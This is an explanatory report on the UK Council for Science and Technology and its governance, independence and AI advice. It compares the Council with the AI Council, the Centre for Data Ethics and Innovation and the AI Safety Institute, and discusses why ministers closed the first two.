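# The UK Council for Science and Technology and the other bodies advising government on AI

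## What is the Council for Science and Technology, and who runs it?

The Council for Science and Technology (CST) is a committee of outside experts that advises the UK Prime Minister and Cabinet on science and technology issues that cut across government departments. It does not make decisions or award money. Its co-chairs are the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA), who is the government's most senior science adviser, and an independent chair from outside government. The other members are mostly senior figures from universities, business and finance, who serve unpaid and meet four times a year. The CST's *About us* page listed 19 members in January 2026.

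The Council for Science and Technology (CST) advises on many subjects besides AI. In April 2026 its home page featured advice on photonics, climate adaptation and preventing ill health alongside a paper on AI chip design. Three younger bodies have had narrower briefs. The AI Council advised government only on AI from 2019 to 2023. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit set up in 2018, worked on the trustworthy use of data and AI. The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has tested advanced AI models since 2023.

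### From public body to expert committee

The government created the CST in 1993, after the white paper *Realising our potential*, to replace the Advisory Council on Science and Technology. Ministers have changed its remit several times since. Hagan, in *New role for Council on Science and Technology*, reported one change under the science minister David Sainsbury, who wanted the terms of reference to emphasise the cross-cutting nature of the work. In 2011 the government reconstituted the CST with new terms, new members and a new way of working, according to its *Our governance* page.

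In 2013 the CST was an advisory non-departmental public body (NDPB), which meant that it had a role in national government but sat outside any department and operated at arm's length from ministers. This status brought regular outside reviews, and the UK government's *Triennial Review of the Council for Science and Technology* (2014) describes the one that began that year. Four officials from the business department, which was then the CST's sponsor and answered for it within government, took views from more than 40 people. They found that no other body duplicated the CST's work and concluded that it should continue. They also found that knowledge of its terms of reference was patchy, even among its own members.

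The reviewers considered "at length" whether to turn the CST into an advisory group inside the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which the GCSA heads. The Cabinet Office advised against it because it would mean changing either how members were appointed or their independence. The reviewers thought neither change was necessary or desirable, and recommended that the CST stay an NDPB.

The government moved the CST inside a department anyway, most likely in 2016. New classification guidance came out that April, with a ministerial statement recorded in Hansard's *Arm's-length Bodies* (2016). The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook* sets out the guiding principle that a body's class should depend on how much freedom from ministers it needs to do its job. The Cabinet Office's *Functional Review of Bodies Providing Expert Advice to Government* (2017) still lists the CST as an advisory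 NDPB in March 2016, but adds that the business department had reclassified two bodies by the time the review was written a year later. The CST was probably one of them. It became an "expert committee", a group of independent specialists that operates from within a department.

The main loss was outside review. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies 2017* (2017) explains that every NDPB had to undergo a "tailored review" during each parliament, which the department led and the Cabinet Office oversaw and challenged. Expert committees are exempt. They are also left out of the Cabinet Office's annual data collection, and in 2017 the Cabinet Office could not say how many existed. A department can still review its expert committees, and the CST's influence was reviewed in 2021, but no central rule sets a timetable.

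The Cabinet Office found no evidence that the change affected the independence of advisory bodies in general, and the chairs it consulted largely agreed. That finding deserves some caution because it came from a team whose job was to simplify the list of public bodies. University of Birmingham researchers studied the same question in 2015 and also saw little practical change, although some chairs told them that ministers had become harder to reach. The CST should have less trouble with access than most advisory bodies, because its terms guarantee a yearly meeting with the Prime Minister.

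The CST met some of the Cabinet Office's indicators for an expert committee but not others. It had a small secretariat and a general advisory role, which both suggested expert committee status. But its responsibilities spanned government, and it had 16 members in March 2017, while the guidance associated expert committees with fewer than ten.

### How a piece of advice gets made

The Council for Science and Technology's 2024 ways-of-working document gives the fullest account of its procedures. Under it, the Prime Minister appoints members for three years, renewable up to a total of six, and either side can end the appointment with three months' notice. The presidents of the national academies (such as the Royal Society) and the chair of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, hold seats by virtue of their positions.

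According to the candidate pack that the Council for Science and Technology issued for a vacancy closing in January 2026, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology makes the appointment. The terms of reference online five months later still gave that power to the Prime Minister. The Prime Minister may have delegated the choice, but neither document mentions this. The rest of the pack closely matches the older rules, with an unpaid three-year term at two days a month. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Dame Angela McLean, chaired the selection panel, which also included the Council's independent co-chair, Lord Browne of Madingley, and one outside member. The panel wanted a social or behavioural scientist, and knowledge of AI was one of several optional criteria.

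The Prime Minister or another minister can ask the CST to work on a topic, and members can suggest their own. The CST periodically invites the Prime Minister to name areas of interest, and it checks whether the Prime Minister is interested in its own ideas before doing much work on them. It can decline a request, though the reviewers noted in 2013 that it had rarely done so.

A subgroup then does most of the work on each project. The independent co-chair decides who should lead it, in consultation with the secretariat. Under the guidance, its members should include both people who know the subject and people without an obvious prior view of it. The subgroup can bring in outside specialists for a limited period without using the public appointments process, and it disbands when the project ends. The secretariat, a handful of civil servants, gathers and analyses the evidence and drafts the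 conclusions and recommendations. Departments can give their views twice, first when the subgroup collects information and again as its recommendations are developed. Where possible, a "sponsor minister" acts as the contact for the project.

The full CST has to approve the result. Members aim for consensus, and the guidance requires them to acknowledge any substantial disagreement openly. The advice then goes to the Prime Minister, usually as a letter from the co-chairs. In an emergency the independent co-chair can act for the whole CST.

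Under the rules, significant papers should be published as soon as possible after delivery, unless freedom of information law justifies withholding them and ministers approve the exemption. The 2013 reviewers found that reports went online "some time after" the Prime Minister had received them.

### Three ties to government

GO-Science supplies the CST's staff and manages its budget. The co-chairs decide how to spend the budget, in consultation with the secretariat. In 2012–13 the secretariat cost £180,000, of which £130,000 paid for about two full-time staff and the rest for meetings. By 2017 it had 2.5 full-time posts, out of around 60 permanent staff in GO-Science, according to the National Audit Office's *A Short Guide to the Government Office for Science* (2017).

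The head of GO-Science, the GCSA, reports to the Cabinet Secretary and the Prime Minister, but in 2017 GO-Science got its money from the business department, whose top official held the GCSA to account for that money. The National Audit Office suggested thinking of GO-Science as a Cabinet Office unit "embedded within" that department. GO-Science stayed there until February 2023, when the government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The CST's 2024 document still refers to the business department's computer system and appointments team.

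The second tie to government is the GCSA, who co-chairs the CST because of their government post, without an outside appointment or a fixed CST term.

DSIT was the third, as sponsor department. Its appointments team handled applications for the 2026 vacancy, and its senior officials observed the quarterly meetings alongside Treasury officials. Sponsor departments have historically supervised the CST lightly. In 2013 the business department's board did not routinely examine the CST's performance, on the grounds that the CST answered to the Prime Minister. The department's "sponsor team", which was supposed to oversee the CST, was the CST's own secretariat. As a result, few people in government could put pressure on the CST through its sponsor, and few were checking whether it worked well.

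### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The version of the Council for Science and Technology's *Terms of reference* online in June 2026 keeps the basic design of the 2024 document. Most of the differences are in emphasis, but some affect the balance between the CST and ministers.

| | 2024 ways-of-working document | Terms of reference, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | The CST always responds to the Prime Minister, if only to advise against in-depth work | The co-chairs have discretion over all commissions |
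| Advice on priorities | What the government's priorities for science and technology should be | The same, but "to deliver the government's national missions" |
| Cabinet committee | National Science and Technology Council | Science and Technology Cabinet Committee |
| Seats by right of office | GCSA, academy presidents, chair of UK Research and Innovation | No mention of any except the GCSA |
| Secretariat's duty to respect the CST's independence | In the general guidance | In the terms themselves |
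| DSIT | Sponsor and observer | Observer; no mention of a sponsor |

The first and second-to-last changes strengthen the CST's position slightly. The reference to national missions weakens it, since the CST is asked how science can serve goals ministers have already chosen, but members can still raise other matters they consider important. The absence of the academy presidents may be an oversight, because the *Our governance* page still lists them. DSIT remained an observer until it was abolished in July 2026.

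### How independent is it?

The 2024 document divides duties between the co-chairs. The independent co-chair plans the work programme, speaks for the CST in public, and chairs any item that might conflict with the GCSA's government role. The GCSA helps the CST reach ministers and obtain information, chairs discussions about how its advice is being received, and advises members on the "likely government reaction" to their proposals. This advice could help members make a stronger case for proposals that ministers are likely to reject, but it could also lead them to drop those proposals without saying so.

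The CST's secretariat must give impartial support and respect the council's independence at all times, but its staff draft the recommendations and work in an office run by the GCSA. The Cabinet Office's 2017 review suggested a secretariat separate from the host department as one remedy where a body's independence might be in doubt. In 2013, however, CST members had told reviewers that they placed a high value on having the secretariat and the GCSA located together.

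The same review found that departments' use of CST reports varied widely and depended partly on how far the CST had involved them during the work. In *Providing Science Advice To Government*, Dame Nancy Rothwell (2020), the outgoing independent co-chair, credited the GCSA's connections with helping members and wrote that the CST's recommendations "are almost always enacted". Her main recent example was advice on net zero emissions, which she said had led to new structures in government. She didn't say how many recommendations had been made or adopted, and she was writing to attract applicants for her own job, so her account is good evidence of the CST's access to government but weaker evidence of its influence.

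The case against the CST's closeness to government starts with the instruction that there should be "no surprises" when it reports. The document also calls for the CST to work at a distance from government. Early warning lets officials correct mistakes, but it also lets them argue against a recommendation before anyone outside has seen it. The published minutes do not attribute views to individuals, so it is hard to tell whether a proposal changed because the evidence changed or because a department objected.

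The CST can give advice in confidence if both co-chairs agree that this will make the advice more useful, so the independent co-chair can refuse confidentiality. The public can't compare advice that stays secret with what the government later did, so the letters on the CST's website may understate both its influence and its disagreements with ministers.

The GCSA and a panel of independent advisers judge whether a member should be removed for "grave misconduct", which gives a serving government official a say over people whose job is to advise government candidly. In practice members have little to lose, because they draw no salary from the role and most hold senior posts elsewhere. Their freedom to reach their own view therefore looks fairly secure. They depend much more on government for staff and information, and ministers ultimately decide whether a paper can stay unpublished.

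## How did the AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation differ from the Council, and why did they end?

The AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) worked only on data and AI and dealt mainly with departments, while the CST covers all of science and reports to the Prime Minister. The AI Council was also charged with leading the UK's AI sector, a role outside the CST's remit. In 2023 the government closed the AI Council and then, less than three months later, the CDEI's advisory board. It said that members' terms had ended and that it wanted a wider and more flexible group of experts. Ministers could have kept both groups going by appointing new members, as they later did at the CST.

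### An adviser that also led the industry

The AI Council grew out of a 2017 review of the UK's AI industry by Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. In 2018 the government and industry agreed a billion-pound "AI Sector Deal", and the government set up the Office for AI, a unit shared by the business and digital departments. Asians in Tech's *AI experts to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the online AI platform CognitionX, would chair the AI Council, Hall would promote AI skills, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would advise the new office.

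The UK government named the other members of the AI Council on 16 May 2019. *Leading experts appointed to AI Council* lists 21 members besides Goldstaub, including executives from Ocado, Mastercard, Microsoft and DeepMind, professors, and the heads of public research bodies. The digital secretary, Jeremy Wright, said the AI Council would "represent the UK AI Sector on the international stage".

The AI Council's terms of reference gave it two jobs. It was an expert committee, like the CST, and it advised "across government" on the responsible adoption of AI. It was also supposed to provide "high-level leadership of the AI ecosystem", which meant connecting companies with academics, working on public perception and raising the profile of a government AI programme. Its web page listed "tackling negative perceptions" of AI as part of one of its three main areas of focus.

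The CST has no comparable duty to promote anything. The UK government's *New Co-Chair of the Prime Minister’s Council for Science and Technology*, from April 2021, describes the CST's remit as advice on matters such as the opportunities and risks of new technology, skills and the government's scientific priorities. It is awkward for a committee responsible for improving AI's image to warn ministers about AI. But companies had more reason to give their time to a body that could also help their industry.

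The AI Council sat lower in government than the CST. The business and digital secretaries invited its chair to serve, then invited the members jointly with the chair. Civil servants from the Office for AI staffed it and advised on its annual priorities. Its chair expected to meet those two ministers once a year, whereas the CST's terms provide for a yearly meeting with the Prime Minister. But departments had to respond to the AI Council's recommendations at its next meeting, which was a useful protection.

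The AI Council published its main piece of advice, the *AI Roadmap*, in January 2021. The roadmap drew on the AI Council's members and more than 100 other experts, and made 16 recommendations on research, skills, data and public trust, and the adoption of AI. Above all, it recommended a national AI strategy, with investment growing for a decade or more. It also proposed a ten-year skills programme running from apprenticeships to research fellowships, AI and data literacy for everyone, and ways for the public to scrutinise automated decisions. The government published a National AI Strategy later that year and, when it closed the AI Council, credited it with a key role in developing the strategy. That credit may have been generous, as it came in a closing notice, but the strategy did match the AI Council's main request.

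The *AI Roadmap* also shows the difficulty of combining the two jobs. Its second recommendation was assured long-term public funding for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The institute's chief executive, Sir Adrian Smith, sat on the AI Council. Members served as individuals, and the recommendation may well have been right, but leaders of a sector were advising ministers to spend more on it. The CST has a similar problem, since the heads of the national academies and of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) sit on it, but its broader membership makes it harder for one field to dominate.

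### The CDEI's staff and its board

The CDEI, launched in June 2018, combined a staff unit inside government with an advisory board of outside experts. The staff ran projects and wrote guidance for public bodies and companies, and the board helped set their direction. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* describes a more ambitious original remit for the board, which was to anticipate gaps in governance, agree best practice and tell the government where it needed new policy or regulation.

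Many people involved expected the CDEI to become independent. In The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, a former senior official said the original assumption was that it would leave government and gain a basis in law, or at least become an arm's-length body. It never did, and in 2023 the government brought it entirely inside DSIT. By then, according to the same official, the CDEI was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, and ministers "weren't invested" in its work.

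The CDEI's best-known product was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard of November 2021, which helps public bodies publish information about the algorithms they use to make decisions. In June 2023 it published a collection of techniques for AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as they should. The board also supported a UK–US prize for privacy-protecting technologies and the design of a competition to reduce bias in AI systems.

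This was more practical than the CST's work of writing letters of advice and leaving others to decide whether to act. The CDEI's staff could build the tool, but they could not make anyone use it. One board member told The Record that central government had not widely adopted the transparency standard and had failed to promote it in its March 2023 AI white paper.

| | CST | AI Council | CDEI advisory board |
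|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1993 | May 2019 | November 2018 |
| End | Still operating | June 2023 | September 2023 |
| Advised | Prime Minister and Cabinet | Government, mainly through the Office for AI; also led the AI sector | The CDEI's staff and government |
| Appointed by | Prime Minister, under its terms of reference | Business and digital secretaries, with the chair | Ministers, through the standard public appointments process |
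| Staffed by | GO-Science | Office for AI | The CDEI |
| AI remit | One subject among many | All of AI policy, including skills, research and adoption | Trustworthy use of data and AI |
| Typical output | Letters of advice | Discussions with ministers and occasional reports | Guidance to staff on projects and standards |

### Shared members, but no recorded joint work

The CST and the AI Council both watched for new technologies and advised on skills and research. CST advice had helped create the Alan Turing Institute, which the AI Council later wanted to expand.

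The AI Council and the CST also shared a member for a time. Sir Mark Walport, a former GCSA and CST co-chair, joined the AI Council in May 2019 while running UKRI, a job that came with a CST seat. The Council for Science and Technology's *Meeting summary* (2019) lists him among those who attended in June. By September 2020 the AI Council (2020) minutes described him as "formerly" of UKRI, but he stayed on the AI Council until it closed.

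Sir Adrian Smith also sat on both councils at once, and for longer. Smith joined the AI Council as head of the Turing and later gained a CST seat as president of the Royal Society. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST register of members' interests* (2024) lists Smith as an ex-officio CST member and a "Member, UK AI Council" in an entry last reviewed in February 2021. Both roles continued until June 2023, when Smith attended the first day of a CST meeting on 14 June and, a week later, sent apologies for the AI Council's last meeting.

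Dame Ottoline Leyser, Walport's successor at UKRI, sat on the CST and observed AI Council meetings in 2021 and 2022. The AI Council's 2023 minutes list her under "Council members", but its membership list does not include her, so she was probably still an observer. Chris Bishop of Microsoft was on the AI Council in September 2020 and on the CST by April 2021, though it is unclear whether the two roles overlapped. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Dame Patricia Hodgson both served on the AI Council and the CDEI board, and Lawrence became the board's interim chair.

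All this gave the bodies easy ways to share information, but their minutes show little organised cooperation. The CST's summaries for June 2019 and June 2023 and the AI Council's minutes for April and June 2023 do not mention the other body, or record any joint work or agreed division of labour. Leyser's visits came closest to a regular link, but the AI Council (2021) minutes for May list Leyser as chief executive of UKRI, not as a CST member.

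The silence is somewhat surprising, because the CST did hear from other advisory bodies. UK government minutes show that the chair of the Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises on rules for new technology, briefed CST members on its recent reports and plans. The CST may have left AI to the specialists. Its work programme in March 2023 covered engineering biology, international partnerships, the creative industries and space, but had no AI project (UK government, 2023). The CST still discussed AI that June, at a meeting held seven days before the AI Council's last. According to the Council for Science and Technology's *CST meeting summary 14 and 15 June 2023* (2023), members advised the Chancellor on the growth opportunities AI offered and heard from the Prime Minister about the coming AI safety summit.

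### Why did ministers close them?

The AI Council had some warning, as the government had promised in its March 2023 white paper to review the AI Council's role. In April, members heard about the new Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute, and its initial £100 million in funding (AI Council, 2023). They offered their support and welcomed further engagement.

At the AI Council's final meeting on 21 June, a DSIT director set out plans to consult experts from across technology individually, as issues arose. The AI Council (2023) minutes record no objection to the closure, but members wanted the new arrangement to provide "critical challenge" and a range of viewpoints. The rest of the 90-minute meeting covered regulation and AI safety research. The UK government's *AI Council* (2023), a notice published on 7 July, said that members' terms were ending and that a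 "wider group of expert advisers" would cover priorities across DSIT, including AI. It quoted the white paper's promise of a review but gave no findings.

The CDEI board's eight members learned in August that their board would close too, and it closed on 9 September. The government did not publicly announce the closure, and it updated the board's web page without alerting subscribers. After The Record first reported the closure, DSIT gave much the same reasons as it had for the AI Council.

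The argument about members' terms is weak for the AI Council. The notice said that members served for up to three years, but the terms of reference allowed a second term. Of the 19 people on the final membership list, 17 had been members since May 2019, so they had presumably started second terms in 2022 that could have run until 2025. The CDEI board is a more straightforward case, since the four members who later wrote about their time there had all served from 2021 to 2023. Even so, one member told Computer Weekly that there was "certainly an option for the board to continue".

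When ministers want to keep a committee, they appoint new members to it, as they have with the Council for Science and Technology (CST). In February 2025 the CST removed eight former members from its register of interests and added eight new ones. One of the new members was Priya Lakhani, founder of the education company CENTURY Tech, who had served on the AI Council from its first appointments until it closed.

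The wish for flexibility is easier to believe. DSIT was a few months old and covered far more than AI, so it had good reason to want experts in other fields. But it still used formal boards. In early September 2023, just before the CDEI board closed, the government appointed an advisory board for the taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce.

CDEI board members attributed this to a change in priorities. One told The Record anonymously that the taskforce was interested in generative AI and longer-term security threats, whereas the CDEI had worked on "actual tools that are being used". A former member suggested to Computer Weekly that politicians found future existential risks an easier subject because present uses of AI raise awkward questions about public policy. Lawrence had "strong suspicions" about the closure and said nobody had discussed it with him beforehand.

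Some annoyance is to be expected from members who had lost their positions, and their public comments were much warmer. In the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), Lawrence and three colleagues praised its staff and projects. But this appeared on the government's own website, where complaints were unlikely, and members could admire the staff and still think ministers had lost interest.

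In *A New National Purpose* (2023), a Tony Blair Institute report, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague argued that government advisers had been too slow to notice the most advanced AI. They said that no official channel had picked up on transformers, the design behind modern language models, or on their use in such models until ChatGPT was headline news. Because they believed that the best expertise was in leading companies and that senior professors were often far from the cutting edge, they recommended that the government dissolve the AI Council, seek more input from those companies and have the taskforce report directly to the Prime Minister.

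This criticism has some merit. None of the *AI Roadmap*'s 16 recommendations mentions large language models or artificial general intelligence, and the AI Council's membership barely changed in four years while the technology changed a great deal. But the *AI Roadmap* did say that recent advances had come from making datasets, networks and computing power vastly larger, which was an important reason for them. The AI Council also had a DeepMind executive among its members at both the beginning and the end, so it was hardly cut off from industry. And relying more on leading AI companies would have made conflicts of interest worse, since those companies had the most to gain or lose from government policy.

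The report probably did not cause the closure. It came out on 13 June, eight days before the final meeting, and the government had announced its review in March. The report does show that influential people outside government wanted a similar change. The government's new interest in frontier AI seems the most likely reason ministers let both bodies end while AI was becoming more important to them, although no official document says so.

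### What replaced them

The CDEI's staff unit continued for 16 months after its board ended. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping the word "ethics". The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the new name better described the unit's work on tools for adopting AI responsibly, UKAuthority reported. Donelan also removed the Office for AI's separate name, on the grounds that AI had become central to all of DSIT.

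The unit itself broke up the following January. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explained that staff working on the public sector would join the Government Digital Service, which builds digital services for government. The AI assurance team went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the team studying public attitudes went to work on digital inclusion. DSIT reasonably wanted specialists closer to the people introducing the technology, and the work continued, but no unit was now devoted solely to responsible AI. Marion Oswald, one of the departing board members, had hoped in 2023 that the CDEI would keep its "distinct identity".

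The promised pool of advisers took much longer to appear, at least publicly. On 26 October 2023, four months after the AI Council's last meeting, a DSIT minister told Parliament that the department "will be establishing" the group (Scully, 2023, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*). All the AI Council's members had been invited to join, but it is unclear how many accepted or whether DSIT consulted them.

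DSIT launched its College of Experts on 18 June 2026, almost exactly three years after the AI Council's last meeting. The College closely matches what ministers had described in 2023, a group of independent specialists in many fields, including AI, whom officials could consult at short notice. However, neither DSIT's recruitment notice nor the launch announcement from LSE (2026) connects it to that promise. The University of Bath's *Professor David Ellis appointed to DSIT College of Experts* puts its membership at 71, chosen from nearly 1,200 applicants. The recruitment notice, which closed in January 2026, referred to "expanding" the College, so a smaller version probably existed earlier.

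The College recruited through an open competition and brought in far more expertise than either of the defunct bodies could. Its members worked up to five unpaid days a year, reviewing papers, testing assumptions in business cases and joining discussions. But they mostly answered questions that officials chose, whereas the AI Council could set its own priorities, publish a report under its own name and expect departments to reply. DSIT offered the College's members none of those powers in its notice, and the government abolished DSIT a month after the College's launch.

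## What did the Council advise on AI, and how did that differ from the AI Safety Institute's work?

The CST has mostly advised on how the UK could benefit from AI, through investment, training and better facilities. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) tests advanced models to find out what harm they could do. The two bodies rarely worked on the same topics, and their documents record almost no contact between them. Ministers also had closer sources of advice on AI than the CST, including DSIT's officials and, from August 2025, an adviser to the Prime Minister who was also AISI's chief technology officer.

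### From robots to chips

In October 2016 the CST's co-chairs, Walport and Rothwell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Theresa May, about the combination of robotics, automation and AI. They argued in *Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence (RAAI)* (2016) that the UK had missed its chance with industrial robots but could still lead in the next generation, which would cope better with unfamiliar surroundings. They cited an estimate that these technologies would affect global markets by up to $4.5 trillion a year by 2025, and research suggesting that robots had helped productivity in 17 countries about as much as steam had in 19th-century Britain.

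They wanted the government to choose a few "challenge areas" and run competitions in them with tight deadlines and open entry, like those run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They thought health and social care looked promising, as did hazardous environments such as nuclear sites. They also recommended more facilities where companies could try out equipment and get advice, and more doctoral training, since demand for places at some centres was up to ten times the supply.

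The main social risk the Council discussed was unemployment. It expected some workers to be displaced even if new jobs eventually outnumbered the lost ones, and it wanted the government to help retrain them. It found little robust evidence on the subject but thought the government could not wait for more before making policy. It also argued that failing to invest would put more jobs at risk, and so treated unemployment as another reason to adopt the technology. It did not discuss bias, misuse or loss of control.

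The Prime Minister's reply (10 Downing Street, 2016) dealt mainly with skills, listed work already under way in schools and universities, and promised a "fuller response" in due course. The web page for the Council's letter, *Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence* (Council for Science and Technology, 2016), has only this short reply, so the fuller one either never came or was never published there.

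The CST came closer to addressing the risks of AI in September 2018, when it wrote about how government should regulate new technology in general. The Government Office for Science's *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* (2021) reproduces its four recommendations. One was that officials should look ahead for technologies that might need new rules or raise ethical problems. The CST suggested data and AI in medicine as a priority, alongside synthetic biology and genome editing. The other recommendations covered flexible standards, a single point of contact for innovators with questions about regulation, and better evaluation of new regulatory methods.

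In March 2024 the Council for Science and Technology (CST) met its US counterpart, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, in Washington, and the two issued a *Joint Statement to Leaders* (2024). It deals with AI safety more directly than any other CST document, but only in general terms, with no proposals for testing models or for binding rules. The councils encouraged countries to cooperate on AI, including through the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had agreed at the UK's AI safety summit the previous November. They noted that private money was driving AI development, and asked both governments to consider how much public research was needed to secure the benefits "while minimising harms". They also supported safe access to data. According to the CST's *Joint meeting summary, March 2024* (2024), members also discussed the energy efficiency of AI computing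 and which uses of AI to prioritise.

The Council for Science and Technology gave its most detailed AI advice in July 2025, on hardware. In *Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), Professor Nick McKeown and three other members proposed that companies in the UK launch 50 new AI chip products in five years, designing the chips in the UK and paying overseas factories to make them. A leading-edge chip cost roughly $50–100 million to design, whereas a factory cost about $20 billion to build. The group expected the AI chip market to grow by about 30% a year until 2030, compared with 8% for semiconductors as a whole.

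The UK would need far more chip designers. The industry already needed about 7,000 more over five years, and the group allowed another 100 for each new product, making 12,000 in total. A tenth of the UK's electronic engineering graduates would supply only 4,500 if they went into chip design. The total may be too high because it assumes a separate team for every chip, and some teams could finish more than one in five years. But even the existing need for 7,000 was well above the likely supply.

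Two of the six recommendations were about training, in chip design and in optoelectronics, which uses light to carry data between chips. The CST also wanted:

- DSIT and the Ministry of Defence to set clear objectives for the industry and coordinate their spending;
- public investors to support companies from first grant to full production;
- affordable facilities for small companies and academics;
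- help for start-ups to get access to technology held by overseas chipmakers.

The Council accepted that this would mean cutting support elsewhere, and suggested giving lower priority to compound materials, an area where the UK has long been strong. Its security concerns were about supply, particularly the danger of UK data centres being filled with chips from one dominant company. The advice doesn't address the safety of the AI systems that would run on those chips.

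Other CST work also leaned towards economic opportunity. The Council for Science and Technology's *Meeting summary, September 2023* (2023) records advice on the energy demands of very large data centres, and that December members heard about the computing power the UK needed for AI. The Council for Science and Technology's *Meeting minutes, December 2025* (2026) list AI in robots and other devices as a possible UK speciality. The 2026 photonics letter was about growth and global leadership in that sector. Nearly all of the 2016 and 2025 advice is about economic opportunity. The joint statement includes a few sentences on safety, and the 2018 letter treats AI as one of several technologies that might need new rules.

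### Did ministers act on the advice?

The best evidence on the CST's influence is the 2021 review. Mairead Ryan, a Cambridge doctoral student, spent half her working time on it during a six-month placement at GO-Science. She interviewed 24 people, including CST members, secretariat staff and the officials responsible for acting on the advice. The interviews covered three letters: one from 2016 on entrepreneurship education, one from 2017 on technology for people who need care, and the 2018 letter on regulation.

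Ryan judged that the government had enacted all four recommendations in the 2018 letter, three of the four in the 2017 letter, and some of those in the 2016 letter. She had looked for letters with mixed results, so these figures don't give a success rate for the CST as a whole. She didn't say why she left out the robotics and AI letter, which was among the eight she could have chosen, but it may be because she preferred letters with more specific recommendations.

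Eight factors separated the recommendations that the government enacted from those it did not:

- **Resources:** whether the secretariat had enough staff and time.
- **Vision:** whether the CST knew early on what it wanted to change.
- **Horizon scanning:** whether it had found out what government was already planning.
- **Trust building:** whether it had involved the right officials.
- **Specificity:** whether the recommendation was precise enough to carry out.
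- **Actionability:** whether it was within the government's control.
- **Follow-up:** whether anyone promoted the advice after publication.
- **Ownership:** whether a particular team was responsible for acting on it.

Some of the interviews show how easily a letter could be forgotten. One official had nobody to discuss a letter with when it came out, thought "that's nice, that'll do" and moved on. Another participant described three tight recommendations that officials had helped to devise, "if not written for themselves", and a fourth that was never clear. Working this closely with officials probably made the advice more practical. But it also means that if the government carried out a recommendation, that is weaker evidence of influence, since its own staff may already have wanted to do it.

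Ryan's standard for "enacted" was also generous. The 2018 letter called for a "one-stop-shop" for innovators, and the government responded by consulting on a digital guide to regulation. The guide passed an early test in April 2021, but officials then paused its development. In June 2025, according to the Council for Science and Technology's *Meeting summary, June 2025* (2025), members were again discussing a one-stop shop, this time with the new Regulatory Innovation Office. The government did more with the recommendation on looking ahead, setting up the Regulatory Horizons Council in 2020.

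The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) was reviewing work in which its own staff had taken part, and the secretariat had compiled most of the information about what government did after each letter. Policy officials were less likely than CST or GO-Science people to agree to an interview, and those who did were recalling events from several years earlier. GO-Science acknowledges that the study could not show whether the CST's advice caused any of the outcomes. Even where a government document cited the CST, participants disagreed about how much difference the letter had made.

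The factors still help in comparing the CST's two main pieces of AI advice. In its 2016 letter, the CST left "government", business and academics to choose the challenge areas together, without naming a department to lead. Its chip advice sets a numerical target, and five of the six recommendations name the departments responsible. But only one of the six gives the job to a single department, and many of Ryan's interviewees had found that shared responsibility slowed things down.

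The government does not seem to have published a direct reply to the chip advice, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published the following June, addresses many of the same subjects. It includes a £12 million doctoral training centre in chip design, access to a network of chip manufacturers, and up to £150 million from the British Business Bank for a new investment fund. It also gives the Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult, a publicly backed technology centre, a new focus on AI hardware. This is perhaps the closest match to the CST's advice, which had reported complaints that the Catapult was expensive and poorly suited to small companies.

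The plan's main text does not mention the CST, and some of its measures were probably coming anyway. When the CST reported, DSIT already had preliminary plans for student bursaries. Bursaries were due to rise from 300 in 2025–26 to 500 two years later, far fewer than the 12,000 designers the CST wanted. The largest item, a £750 million supercomputer with £400 million of that set aside to buy specialised chips, has no equivalent among the CST's recommendations. The advice may have strengthened the case for a plan of this kind, but there is no good evidence that it led to one.

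### A government body that tests models

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce. In June 2023 ministers chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says that Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and that the taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had authority to act quickly. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, published after the group took that name, reports that the taskforce's new director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office in Downing Street.

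In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced on 26 October that the government would establish the AI Safety Institute (AISI). He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies developing it, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He said only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. AISI would examine new types of AI for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. Sunak also said that the UK would not rush to regulate, which left AISI to negotiate access to companies' models.

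Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the safety summit, described the negotiations to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Nine leading developers had agreed to work with governments to test their next models for extreme risks before release. Clifford thought testing by companies alone had two weaknesses: the companies did not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats, and competition would push them to release models sooner.

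Clifford also set out the principle that governments testing a model should have at least the kind of access the public would get. Testing a chatbot might be enough if the company planned to offer the model only in that form, but if it planned to release the full model or let customers train it further, testers needed to try that too. Testers also had to think like an attacker, so the UK's agreements prevented companies from using the testers' inputs in later models.

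| | CST | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Role in AI | Advice on AI as one subject among many | Testing advanced models and researching their risks |
| People | Unpaid members, about two days a month, with a small secretariat | Employed technical staff |
| Evidence | Existing research, interviews and members' experience | Its own tests, some of them before a model's release |
| Relations with AI companies | Members and guests from industry | Agreements on access to models |
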